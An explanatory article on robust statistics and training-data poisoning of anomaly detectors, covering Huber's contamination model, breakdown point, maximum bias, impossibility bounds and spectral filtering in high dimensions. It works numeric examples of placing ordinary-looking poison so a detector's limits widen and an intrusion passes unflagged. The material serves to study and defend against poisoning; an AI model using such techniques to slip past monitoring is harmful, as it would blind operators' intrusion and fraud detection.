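# Why robust estimators fail against poison that mimics normal data

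## What robust estimators promise and which errors they assume

An anomaly detector is a program that learns a description of normal data and flags whatever lies too far from it. Network operators use anomaly detectors to spot intrusions, and banks use them to spot stolen cards. The detector learns from training data, usually a record of recent activity, so an attacker who generates part of that activity also supplies part of the training data. Security researchers call a training point poison when an attacker supplies it to change what the detector learns.

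Statisticians dealt with bad data long before anyone attacked a detector. They use robust estimators, which are statistics, such as the median, whose values stay bounded when a limited share of the data is arbitrary. The theorems behind these estimators hold whether the bad data comes from accidents or attackers. However, their guarantees are narrower than the word "robust" suggests, and the difference matters most when the bad points look ordinary.

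A simple detector might monitor one number, such as the rescaled traffic on a network link. Legitimate values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector estimates the centre and spread from its training data, then flags any new value more than three times the estimated spread from the estimated centre. If both estimates are exact, the limits are −3 and 3, and about one legitimate value in 370 triggers a false alarm. An intrusion that produces a value of 5 is flagged.

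### How an attacker gets into the training data

Normal behaviour changes as traffic grows and users install new software, so a detector with last year's limits starts to flag ordinary activity. Operators therefore retrain on recent data, at intervals or continuously. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used the example of a network intrusion detector to point out that a continually updated learner changes its predictions over time by design, which gives an adversary a chance to shape the change. They added that gradual attacks of this kind may be hard to detect.

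An attacker can also leave the training data alone and work on the finished model. The first axis of the classification in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) separates attacks on training ("causative"), which change what the model learns, from attacks at the time of use ("exploratory"), which exploit mistakes the model already makes. In the example, an exploratory attacker leaves the limits at −3 and 3 and reworks the intrusion until it registers as 2.9. The paper describes how Tan and colleagues did this by rewriting exploits of two Unix programs. The detector compared short runs of system calls with runs it had seen in normal use, and the shortest unfamiliar run in the rewritten exploits was longer than the detector's window.

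An intruder who attacks the training data moves the limit and leaves the intrusion at 5. The same paper gives an example from spam filtering. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart. If it retrains on the harmless mail before the campaign begins, it learns to let the pitch through. A person who inspected the harmless mail would find nothing wrong with it, because only its purpose is malicious.

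Robust estimators address only attacks on training. They keep the limits near where unpoisoned data would have put them, but they don't help detect an intrusion that already falls within those limits.

### What one wild value does to four statistics

The simplest detector measures the centre of the data with the mean and the spread with the standard deviation. The standard deviation squares each point's distance from the mean, so distant points affect it heavily. A robust detector uses the median (the middle value of the sorted data) and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the points from their median.

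The MAD must be rescaled before it can estimate the standard deviation. Half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the raw MAD is 0.6745 times the standard deviation. Multiplying by 1.4826 (1/0.6745) corrects for this. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the same correction as a division by Φ⁻¹(3/4), the value below which three quarters of a standard normal distribution lies.

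Suppose the training data consist of ten honest values: −1.5, −1.0, −0.7, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. An attacker then replaces −1.5 with 1,000.

| | Ten honest values | With 1,000 in place of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 100.15 |
| Standard deviation | 0.93 | 316.2 |
| Median | 0 | 0.25 |
| MAD × 1.4826 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Limits from mean and standard deviation | −2.80 to 2.80 | −848 to 1,049 |
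| Limits from median and MAD | −3.11 to 3.11 | −2.86 to 3.36 |

One value out of ten has made the ordinary detector useless. It would now accept an intrusion at 5 or at 500, and even the value 1,000 itself, which lies only 2.85 standard deviations from the mean it shifted. A larger value in its place would also be accepted, because no point in a sample of ten can lie more than 9/√10, or 2.85, standard deviations from the sample mean. Statisticians call this masking. It is one reason why the traditional routine of deleting outliers first and averaging the rest does not replace robust methods, a point the online textbook chapter *Robust estimators* also makes.

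The median also moved, by a quarter of a spread. Replacing a point in the lower half of the data with one in the upper half changed the middle pair from −0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.4. Any new value above 0.4, even a million, would have given the same median.

Masking also occurs in real data. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, re-examined a famous sample of ten differences in the extra sleep that patients gained from two drugs, which textbooks had copied for decades as an example of normal data. Nine of the values run from 0.0 to 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, but the roughly one dozen alternatives Hampel tried all fell between 1.24 and 1.40, with the median at 1.30. Measured by the mean and standard deviation, the value 4.6 is 2.5 spreads out, so a three-spread rule does not flag it. Measured by the median and MAD, it is 5.6 spreads out, so the same rule does.

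### Huber's contamination model

The statistician Peter Huber gave the subject its standard model in 1964. Let P be the distribution of honest data and ε the contamination share, the fraction of training points that come from somewhere else. The training data then follow the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

in which Q is the distribution of the bad points. Each training point is honest with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it may be anything.

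The general form of the model places no restriction on Q. Zhao explains that Q needs neither light tails nor any relation to P, and that an adversary may choose it. Q can be a spike at 1,000 or a narrow heap at 2.5, inside the detector's limits. Barreno and colleagues explain in their 2010 paper that robust statistics conventionally treats the unknown source as adversarial in order to bound its effect. A theorem that holds for every Q therefore also holds for a hostile Q, so attackers don't require a new theorem.

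The median has a good error guarantee. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) states it for normal data with standard deviation 1 and a contamination share ε below one third. With probability at least 95%, the median of n points lies within a constant times (1/√n + ε) of the true centre. The 1/√n term is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as data accumulate, but the ε term does not. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model quite pessimistic because no estimator converges to the truth under a constant contamination share, however much data it gets.

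### Accidents as the usual test case

Most of the early motivation for robust estimators came from accidental errors, although the mathematics also allows for deliberate ones. Hampel lists measurement blunders, wrong decimal points and copying errors, which statisticians call gross errors, and he collected estimates of how common they are. By one account, around 10% of engineering data were "wild shots". A spot check of medical records in a clinic found 8 to 12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings found 5% certain and another 2% suspected. An experienced statistician could find nothing wrong in one set of about 3,000 industrial measurements, but this was considered exceptional. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values are "the rule rather than the exception".

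Nobody chooses where such errors fall. The statistician John Tukey modelled them in 1960 by mixing standard normal data with a small share of values from a normal distribution three times as wide. At a share of 10%, the efficiency of the mean drops to about 70%, so a mean of 100 points is about as accurate as the best available estimate from 70. That is a serious loss for a scientist, and it justified the use of robust methods. About two thirds of the bad values fall between −3 and 3, where the detector would accept them. But they fall equally often on either side of zero, so their effects on the median cancel, whereas an attacker with the same 10% would put every point on the same side.

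Some of the theory assumes that errors cancel. Hampel notes that statisticians take the contaminating distribution to be either completely arbitrary or symmetric, the latter for mathematical convenience. If the contamination is symmetric around the true centre, a sensible estimator has no systematic error, so only its variance needs to be minimised. Huber's most celebrated result, the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance, assumes this symmetry, so it is a poor guide to an attacker who wants to push the estimate in one direction.

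The large comparisons of the period also used random errors. In a 1971 study at Princeton, researchers ran about 70 estimators on about 20 kinds of simulated data, mostly in samples of 20. Tukey then extended the work to classical rules for rejecting outliers. These rules did about as well as the best robust estimators when the contamination lay far from the good data, but considerably worse than many of them when the data had only somewhat more mass in the flanks than a normal distribution. These results showed early that contamination near the good data is difficult to handle, even without an adversary. Hampel wrote of "hidden contamination" that usually nobody can detect, and listed limiting its influence among the aims of the field.

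Robust statistics does consider hostile data. The problem arises when someone chooses or tests a method only by its performance on gross errors. If an engineer adds a few values of 1,000 to the training data, the median barely changes while the mean shifts a lot. This test is useful for errors like misplaced decimal points, but it doesn't measure what happens when 5% of the points sit together at 2.5.

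### What the attacker knows, and when

Huber's model also assumes a *blind* adversary, who must choose the bad points before the sample is drawn and so without seeing it. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) calls such an adversary oblivious and treats Huber's as an especially weak version, because its bad points must also be independent of one another.

A *data-seeing* adversary looks at the sample before corrupting it. In the strong contamination model that Kamath uses, the adversary sees all n points and can replace any share ε of them. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines a milder variant in which the adversary sees the honest points but can only add to them. The milder variant better describes most attackers on a traffic detector, because an outsider may be able to watch a link and send packets over it but can seldom erase other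 people's packets. Replacing −1.5 with 1,000 in the sample above required the stronger adversary.

Hiding the training data stops attackers from fitting the poison to it, but this helps less than one might expect. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any procedure that works on n points against an adversary who cannot see the data can be made to work almost as well against one who can. The modified procedure collects a larger sample, which the adversary may corrupt, and runs the original procedure on n points drawn from it at random. This works because the adversary cannot predict which points will be drawn. The required sample size grows as a polynomial in n, and for data with finitely many possible values, it depends on the number of values only through its logarithm.

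The theorem's general bound on the sample size grows with the fourth power of n, so 100 points become 100 million before any constants. Some increase is unavoidable. For testing the mean of high-dimensional normal data, earlier work had shown that n points suffice against a blind adversary who adds data, but roughly n^(4/3) are needed against one who sees the data. This does not affect the median in one dimension, because Kamath's guarantee already assumes the strong adversary. But an operator can expect little protection from keeping the training set secret.

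Blind and data-seeing adversaries both act on one sample, from which the detector learns once. A *reactive* adversary waits for the detector to retrain, learns or guesses its new limits, and chooses the next batch of poison accordingly. Barreno and colleagues (2010) distinguish the one-shot game, in which each side moves once, from the iterated game, in which the players know everything that happened in earlier rounds. Nelson (2010) illustrates the iterated game in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* with a detector that accepts everything inside a ball of fixed radius around the mean of its data. An attacker who knows where the ball is shifts it over several rounds towards a chosen point outside, until the ball encloses the point and the detector accepts it as benign.

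Blanc and Valiant's equivalence compares two ways of corrupting a single sample from a fixed honest distribution, so it does not cover the reactive adversary. That adversary can change the starting point of the next round, especially when the detector retrains only on points that its current version accepted.

### Breakdown point and maximum bias

The breakdown point is the better known of two measures of how much contamination an estimator can tolerate. It is the smallest share of bad data that can move the estimate without limit. *Breakdown and Groups* gives the definition that David Donoho and Huber introduced in 1983 for a finite sample of n points. The breakdown point is k/n, where k is the smallest number of altered points that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. An estimate of spread can also break down by collapsing to zero, after which the detector would flag almost every point.

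One bad point among n is enough to break down the mean, and that share goes to zero as the sample grows. The median of ten values breaks down when five are bad. If five points are at 1,000, the middle pair contains one clean value and one bad one, and moving the bad one further out can shift their average by any amount. With four bad points, both middle values are still clean. This is why the median is said to have a breakdown point of 50%, the highest that a reasonable estimator of a centre can have.

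A detector can miss intrusions even when the share of poisoned data is below the breakdown point. Suppose an attacker replaces each of the four lowest of the ten honest values (−1.5 to −0.4) with 1,000. The median becomes 1.25, the average of the two largest honest values, and the corrected MAD rises from 1.04 to 1.85. The detector's limits move from ±3.11 to −4.31 and 6.81. Neither statistic has broken down, because no choice of four values could send either one to infinity, but the intrusion at 5 now passes. An intrusion at 6 would also pass, although honest data exceed that value only about once in a billion draws.

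The same reasoning applies when the attacker controls less than 40% of the data or the sample is larger than ten. A breakdown point of 50% guarantees that the harm is finite for any share below one half, but not that it is small. The statistician Xuming He illustrates this by cutting off the value of any estimator of a centre at −n and n, where n is the sample size. The result can never become unbounded, so by definition it never breaks down. If the mean of the ten values with 1,000 among them is cut off this way, the estimate is 10, which is ten standard deviations from the truth. He adds that such a construction violates the spirit of the concept. Hampel calls the breakdown point a "weak and simple, but important global measure".

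A more informative measure is the maximum bias. Write T(F) for the value that an estimator gives on unlimited data from a distribution F. The maximum bias at contamination share ε is

b(ε) = the largest possible |T((1 − ε)P + εQ) − T(P)| over all choices of Q.

The maximum bias b(ε) is the furthest that contamination of a share ε of the data can move the estimate, measured in the same units as the data. The breakdown point is the smallest share at which b(ε) is infinite. An operator who expects an attacker to control 5% of the traffic needs b(0.05), which can't be determined from the breakdown point because two estimators that both break down at 50% can have quite different biases at 5%.

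For a detector, b(ε) matters only relative to the detector's limits. If b(0.05) is a tenth of a spread, the intrusion at 5 is still far outside those limits after one round of poisoning, provided the estimate of spread hasn't moved much either. The harm an attacker can do within the bound therefore depends on the size of b(ε), how much a given shift helps the attacker, and whether points the detector classifies as normal can produce the whole shift. The bound also applies only to a single fit, on data whose honest part comes from P. A detector that retrains every week gives the attacker a new 5% to poison every week, and we can't tell from either measure whether the bound still holds after fifty weeks or the weekly shifts add up.

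## How far hidden poison can move an estimate in one round

For the median of normal data, the maximum bias b(ε) follows from a single equation. Suppose honest values follow a standard normal distribution, and write Φ(x) for the share of them that lies below x. The median of the training data has half of all the points below it. An attacker who wants to push it up as far as possible puts every poisoned point above it, so that only honest points lie below. Honest points make up a share 1 − ε of the total, so the shifted median b satisfies

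(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2.

Solving for b gives the maximum bias,

b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a value. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, derives the formula this way. With 10% poison, the median must have 50/90 of the honest data below it, or 55.6%, where it would otherwise have 50%. The point with 55.6% of a normal distribution below it lies 0.14 standard deviations above the centre.

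| Contamination share ε | Maximum bias of the median, in standard deviations | Straight-line approximation, 1.25ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.61 |

For small shares, the bias is close to √(π/2) × ε, or 1.25ε. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, call this initial slope the contamination sensitivity. According to a textbook rule of thumb that Loh reprints, this linear approximation is accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point, or ε = 12.5% for the median. Beyond that, the true bias grows faster than the approximation, and without limit as ε approaches one half. Adrover and Ruiz point out that for this reason no maximum bias can stay proportional to ε up to the breakdown point. Kamath's guarantee for the median, in which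 the poison term is proportional to ε, therefore covers only values of ε up to a limit below one half.

More data does not reduce any of these figures. The median of n clean normal points has a standard error of about 1.25/√n, which is 0.0125 for 10,000 points. With 10% poison, the bias is eleven times that, and it exceeds the standard error once the sample has more than about 80 points. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) works out how much poison can be present before an estimator becomes noticeably less accurate. For a single measured quantity, the limit is on the order of √n bad points, or about 100 in 10,000. At that level, 1%, the bias and the standard error are almost equal.

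### Whether a better estimator than the median exists

Huber answered part of this question in 1964 by showing that the median has the smallest maximum bias of any translation equivariant estimator. An estimator is translation equivariant if adding 5 to every data point also adds 5 to the estimate. Martin and Zamar (1991), in *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location*, note that the result appeared in a brief section of Huber's paper and that statisticians ignored the general problem for many years. Huber later wrote that for a centre it led to "a rather uneventful theory".

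The median's weakness is its low accuracy on clean data. Its efficiency is 2/π, so the median of 100 clean normal points is only about as accurate as the mean of 64. Martin and Zamar looked for estimators with the smallest possible maximum bias at a higher efficiency, and found that accepting a maximum bias 10% above the median's raises the efficiency to between 85% and 90%. An operator with little data may prefer such an estimator. But it offers no extra protection against poison, because its maximum bias is higher than the figures in the table.

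### Ten per cent poison at 1, 3 and 100

The derivation of b(ε) used only which side of the median the poison is on. If 10% of the data is poison, placing it at 0.15 is enough to move the median as far as that share can move it. For other robust estimators of a centre, the poison must be somewhat farther out to have its full effect. Martin and Zamar plot one of Huber's estimators, which caps the pull of any point more than 1.5 spreads from the estimate. Poison at 2.5 exerts the maximum pull on that estimator and is still within the detector's limits.

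The limits also depend on the estimated spread, so poison has to affect the MAD as well as the median to raise them fully. Take the detector from the earlier example, with its limits at −3 and 3. An attacker supplies 10% of a large training set, all at one value x. If x is above 0.14, the median is 0.14. The MAD is then the distance s from 0.14 within which half of the data lies. Provided that the poison is farther away than s, honest points have to make up that whole half:

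0.9 × [Φ(0.14 + s) − Φ(0.14 − s)] = 0.5.

The solution is s = 0.772. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives an estimated spread of 1.145, and the upper limit is 0.14 + 3 × 1.145, or 3.57. These values are the same for any x above 0.14 + 0.77 = 0.91.

For the ordinary detector, the mean is 0.1x and the variance is 0.9 + 0.09x², so both depend on x.

| Position of the 10% poison | Median | Rescaled MAD | Upper limit | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper limit |
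|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.145 | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.145 | 3.57 | 0.30 | 1.308 | 4.22 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.145 | 3.57 | 10.00 | 30.015 | 100.0 |

The robust detector's upper limit rises to 3.57 in all three cases, and no arrangement of 10% poison can raise it further. A poisoned point shifts the median as much as it can by lying above it, and increases the MAD as much as it can by lying outside the middle half of the data. Every point above 0.91 does both. Robustness provides this cap, which makes a large difference when the poison is at 100. The ordinary detector would then accept an intrusion at 50, while the robust one still flags anything above 3.57.

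But an attacker can reach the cap with ordinary-looking points. About 18% of honest values lie above 0.91, so a value of 1 would not stand out. When the poison is at 1, the ordinary detector's limit is 3.08, which is more accurate than the robust detector's. The mean depends on how far away each point is, so placing 10% of the data at 1 moves it by only 0.10, and the standard deviation hardly changes because 1 is a typical distance from the centre. The median depends only on how many points lie on each side of it, so poison at 1 moves it as much as poison farther out. The two detectors are equally far off when the poison is at about 2.01, and beyond that the ordinary one is worse.

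The attacker can also place the poison too low. Poison at 0.2 moves the median by the full 0.14, but it falls in the middle half of the data and so reduces the estimated spread. The rescaled MAD drops to 0.88 and the upper limit to 2.79, which is tighter than before the attack.

The successful version of the attack would make false alarms rarer, so they would not warn the operator. With the poisoned limits of −3.29 and 3.57, the detector flags about one honest value in 1,500, down from one in 370. It would seem to have improved, although an intrusion at 3.5 now gets through.

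### Poison that a better estimator can discard

Poison at 100 moves the median as far as poison at 1 does, but the two can have different effects on other estimators. One of Tukey's estimators gives no weight to points far from the bulk of the data. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) compares it with the median in simulations that combine normal errors with extreme outliers. As the sample grew, the median's bias stayed near 0.32, the value the formula gives for a 20% share of poison. The bias of Tukey's estimator shrank with more data, although it was large in small samples when the spread was known. The paper proves that this bias goes to zero under these conditions as the sample grows.

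A good estimator can therefore solve the problem of distant poison. An attacker who expects such an estimator will choose ordinary-looking values, because an estimator that discards points at 1 also discards a good part of the honest data.

If the poison made up a tenth of the training data and all of it sat at exactly 1, it would show up as a spike in any histogram. The attacker can remove the spike by spreading the points over the region above 0.91, which leaves the robust limits unchanged. The data would then have too many points on the right, with 26% above 0.91 instead of 18%. But to notice the excess, the operator would have to know the centre of the honest data, which is what the detector is meant to estimate.

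### Two honest distributions behind the same data

The argument that no estimator can solve this problem uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres at −a and a, the difference is largest for the event "the value is above 0". This event has probability Φ(a) under the distribution centred at a and 1 − Φ(a) under the other, so the distance is 2Φ(a) − 1.

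The poisoned detector has in effect fitted a normal distribution with centre 0.14 and standard deviation 1.145 to honest data with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.08. This is well within the bound that Zhao records as folklore for the median and MAD, which is about 3ε, or 0.30 here.

The impossibility argument has four premises.

1. The operator does not know the honest distribution. At least two candidates, P₁ and P₂, with different centres, are possible.
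2. The total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is no more than ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 for a 10% share.
3. The attacker may supply poison with any distribution.
4. The estimator sees the training data and nothing else.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) prove in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* that, under the second and third premises, an attacker can turn either candidate into the same contaminated distribution. Suppose the distance is exactly 1/9. Then P₁ and P₂ share eight ninths of their probability, and we can call the remaining ninth of each its private part. If P₁ is the honest distribution, the attacker supplies poison drawn from the private part of P₂. Honest data make up 90% of the total, so the training data are 80% from the shared part (eight ninths of 90%), 10% from the private part of P₁ and 10% from the private part of P₂. If P₂ is honest, the attacker supplies poison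 drawn from the private part of P₁, which produces the same mixture.

By the fourth premise, the estimator cannot tell which case it is in, so its estimates have the same distribution in both, even if it chooses at random. If the two centres are at −a and a, every estimate is at least a away from one of them. In at least one of the cases, the estimator therefore misses by a or more at least half of the time. This holds for any sample size and any amount of computing power.

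For normal data, a is as large as possible when the total variation distance reaches the value allowed by the second premise:

2Φ(a) − 1 = ε/(1 − ε), so that Φ(a) = 1/(2(1 − ε)).

This is the equation for the median's maximum bias. At a 10% share, the two centres are at −0.14 and 0.14, so every estimator can be wrong by at least 0.14, which is also the median's largest possible error on unlimited data. Diakonikolas and colleagues state the bound in its small-share form, √(π/2) × ε, and note that the median attains it. Their argument from two candidates also covers more estimators than Huber's, which was restricted to translation-equivariant ones and so excluded an estimator that always answers 0. Their argument doesn't need this restriction, because that estimator is also wrong by 0.14 in both cases.

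The construction also shows where the best-hidden poison lies. If we shift the honest centre to 0 and the other candidate's to 0.28, all the poison lies above 0.14, and it is most concentrated near 1.14. An outlier filter set at the detector's original limit of 3 would remove only 2% of it. The attacker needs a good idea of the honest distribution to build this poison but does not need to see the sample, so Huber's blind adversary can do it.

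Chen and colleagues extend this argument from the centre of a normal distribution to a lower bound for any estimation problem. They consider pairs of candidate distributions within ε/(1 − ε) of each other in total variation, and show that no estimator can avoid an error on the order of the largest difference in the quantity of interest between two such candidates. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the same construction for panels of language models that act as judges, and obtains a lower bound proportional to ε/(1 − ε).

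The same argument applies to the detector's estimate of spread, and most of the rise from 3.00 to 3.57 came from the MAD. Two normal distributions with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 1.26 are also 1/9 apart in total variation. The correct upper limit is 3.00 for the first and 3.78 for the second. An attacker with a 10% share can make the training data identical in the two cases, so any limit the detector sets will be off by at least 0.39 in one of them. Some other estimator may do better than the MAD, but it would still be subject to this bound.

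Robust estimation thus bounds the harm from one round of training, and for the centre of normal data the median's bound is exact. This bound applies to the worst attack. An estimator that checks the shape of the data can keep the error below 0.14 against a clumsy attacker who leaves a spike at 1, but no estimator can guarantee this against every attacker.

### When the premises do not hold

The argument does not apply to an operator who already knows the honest distribution, because its first premise fails. That operator can set the correct limits, −3 and 3, without the training data, and so would not need to retrain. Knowing only the distribution's shape does not help, because the normal example already assumes that the operator knows the data are normal with standard deviation 1.

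Partial knowledge of the centre helps if it is precise enough. If the operator is sure that the centre is within 0.05 of last month's value, using that value as the estimate gives an error of at most 0.05, whatever the attacker does. When 10% of the data is poisoned, such knowledge gives a better guarantee than the median only if it confines the centre to a range narrower than 0.28. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, 2026) proves a general version, that the unavoidable error is at most a constant times the width of the range of possible centres.

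Their theorem also covers attacks in which the attacker's share approaches one half. The attacker in their model sees the data and can replace k of the N points, which makes the problem at least about as hard as estimating the centre from N − 2k clean points. With 400 bad points out of 1,000, the operator has the equivalent of at most 200 clean ones. The contamination error also grows without limit near one half, but slowly, as the square root of a logarithm. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that the median's error grows at the same rate as a bound of this form all the way up to one half, so the median remains a sensible choice even under heavy contamination. Beyond one half, as Peng and Neykov note, two different centres can produce the same data however far apart they are.

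Attackers who can delete honest points as well as add their own do more damage. With a 10% share, such an attacker removes a tenth of the data from below the median and adds the same number of points above it. The median moves to the point with 60% of the honest data below it, which is 0.25, compared with 0.14 when the attacker can only add points. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for small shares the unavoidable error also doubles, to about 2.5ε, and that the median attains this bound too. The add-only figure usually applies to a traffic detector, since most attackers can only add data.

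### Honest data that are not normal

The assumption of normality does more to keep the error small than any other assumption. Suppose the operator is estimating the mean of the honest data and knows only that their variance is at most 1. In the training data, 80% of the values are 0, 10% are −3.18 and 10% are 3.18. If the values at 3.18 are poison, the honest data have a mean of −0.35. If the values at −3.18 are poison instead, the honest mean is 0.35. The honest variance is 1 in both cases. No estimator can tell these cases apart, so any estimate is off by at least 0.35 in one of them, which is two and a half times the unavoidable error for normal data.

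The same construction works for any share ε below one half and gives an error of √(ε/(1 − 2ε)), which is close to √ε when the share is small. As the share falls, the errors under the two assumptions differ by a larger factor. At 1% poison, the unavoidable error is at least 0.10 with bounded variance and 0.013 with normal data. With bounded variance, the operator also gains less by shutting attackers out, because halving an error of order √ε requires cutting the attacker's share to a quarter of its current value.

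*On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) gives the best achievable orders of error for three classes of honest data.

| What the operator knows about the honest data | Unavoidable error from poison |
|---|---|
| Normal | of order ε |
| Sub-Gaussian: tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution | of order ε√log(1/ε) |
| Finite variance | of order √ε |

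Poison can move the estimate as far as the middle row shows, even though lighter tails ought to make outliers easier to spot. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain this with two honest distributions, each a normal curve with one tail cut off, the right tail in the first case and the left in the second. The attacker supplies the missing tail. The result is a perfect normal distribution, which gives the operator no reason to suspect anything is wrong, but the honest mean is slightly below the centre in the first case and slightly above it in the second.

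These bounds all concern the mean. In a skewed distribution, the median of the honest data differs from the mean even without poison, so an operator who cannot assume normality should first decide which of the two the detector needs. Network traffic comes in bursts, and unless the operator can rule out honest bursts, a distant point is not evidence of poison. In that case, if the detector relies on the mean, the table of biases for normal data understates how far poison can move the estimate.

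### An unknown contamination share

Every figure so far assumes that ε, the attacker's share of the data, is known. An operator can compute the median without knowing ε, and the median's error is at most b(ε) for the true ε. But an operator who doesn't know ε cannot tell how large that error might be.

An operator cannot determine the contamination share from the training data. Chen and colleagues prove that an attacker with a larger share can produce any distribution available to an attacker with a smaller one. For example, an attacker with a 10% share can imitate one with 5% by drawing half of the poison from the honest distribution. The operator can therefore sometimes establish a minimum share from the data, as when a tenth of the values are at 100, but never a maximum. An operator who plans for 5% expects the median to be wrong by no more than 0.07. If the attacker actually controls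 20% of the traffic, the error can reach 0.32, and the training data may give no sign that the assumption was wrong.

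## Points that look normal singly but not together

Most real detectors take many measurements at once. A network monitor may record the traffic on a hundred links, and a spam filter counts thousands of words. This helps the attacker, because errors too small to notice in any one measurement can add up. But it also lets the operator test how the points are distributed as a group.

Poison can mimic honest data in three ways. In *pointwise mimicry*, each poisoned point passes an outlier test on its own. In *moment mimicry*, the training data as a whole pass every test of means and variances (the first two moments). In *complete mimicry*, a different honest source, perhaps with its own share of bad points, could have produced the whole training set.

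Only complete mimicry defeats every test for separating poison from honest data. The attacker achieved it in the argument with two candidate distributions, and it sets the error that no estimator can avoid. Pointwise mimicry is much easier and can do far more harm when there are many measurements, but an operator can detect it by examining the points together.

### Poison in 100 dimensions

Suppose a detector takes 100 measurements for each data point. In honest data, the measurements are independent and, after rescaling, each follows a standard normal distribution. Each data point is a position in 100-dimensional space, and the honest centre is at zero. A point's distance from the centre is the square root of the sum of its 100 squared measurements. For honest points, each square averages 1, so the sum is close to 100 and the distance is close to 10. The distances have a standard deviation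 of only 0.7, so nearly all honest points lie between 8 and 12 from the centre, and none lie near it.

An attacker who controls 10% of the data puts every poisoned point where all 100 measurements equal 1. Each value is ordinary on its own, and the point lies exactly 10 from the centre. The poison moves the mean by 0.1 in each measurement, for a total shift of √(100 × 0.1²), or 1.0. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives the general form of this attack. With d measurements and a poisoned share ε, poison at distance √d in a single direction moves the mean by ε√d.

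Taking the median of each measurement separately gives a larger error than the ordinary mean. Poison at 1 moves a single median by 0.14, as it did in one dimension, and 100 such shifts combine to a distance of 1.4. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) lists this among several natural approaches whose error grows with √d. Another is the geometric median, the position with the smallest total distance to all the data points. In the example it moves by about 1.1, which also leaves it farther from the truth than the mean.

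| Number of measurements | Typical distance of honest points, and distance of the poison | Shift of the mean | Shift of the separate medians | Variance along the poisoned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 14 | 901 |

Statisticians already had an estimator that avoids this growth, the Tukey median. It takes into account the median along every possible direction, and its error stays of order ε however many measurements there are. But computing it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version that checks a finite set of directions, but the size of that set grows exponentially with the number of measurements, d. Even if it were only 2ᵈ, 100 measurements would require checking about 10³⁰ directions.

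A filter that removes distant points doesn't help either. The poison is 10 from the true centre, in the middle of the range of distances for honest points. But the operator knows only the poisoned mean, and the poison is closer to that mean (9.0) than honest points typically are (10.05). A filter that discards the farthest 5% would therefore discard only honest points.

Along the diagonal, the direction in which all measurements rise together, clean points follow a standard normal distribution and the poisoned points are ten standard deviations out. A single poisoned point is still not unusual, because every clean point is also about ten standard deviations out in the direction from the center to that point. But clean points hardly ever share a direction, so the poison is unusual only because a tenth of the data lies in the same direction.

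### How a spectral filter finds the direction

A shared direction shows up in the variance. To measure the variance along a direction, the operator projects every point onto a line in that direction and computes the variance of the resulting positions. For honest data the answer is 1 whatever the direction. Along the diagonal, the poisoned data give

0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9.9.

The first term is the variation among honest points, and the second comes from the gap of 10 between the honest centre and the poison.

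Checking the measurements one at a time would not reveal this, because each has a variance of 0.99. Any two have a correlation of only 0.09, but there are 4,950 pairs, and all their correlations add to the variance along the diagonal.

The operator can find the direction with a standard calculation on the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. The direction in which the data vary most is the matrix's top eigenvector, and the variance along it is the largest eigenvalue. The set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum, hence the name *spectral filter*. The filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2016 works as follows.

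1. Remove points so far out that no honest point would plausibly be there.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the remaining points and find the direction of greatest variance.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would give, stop and return the mean of the remaining points.
4. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction and find a cut-off beyond which there are many more points than honest data would put there.
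5. Remove the points beyond the cut-off and go back to step 2.

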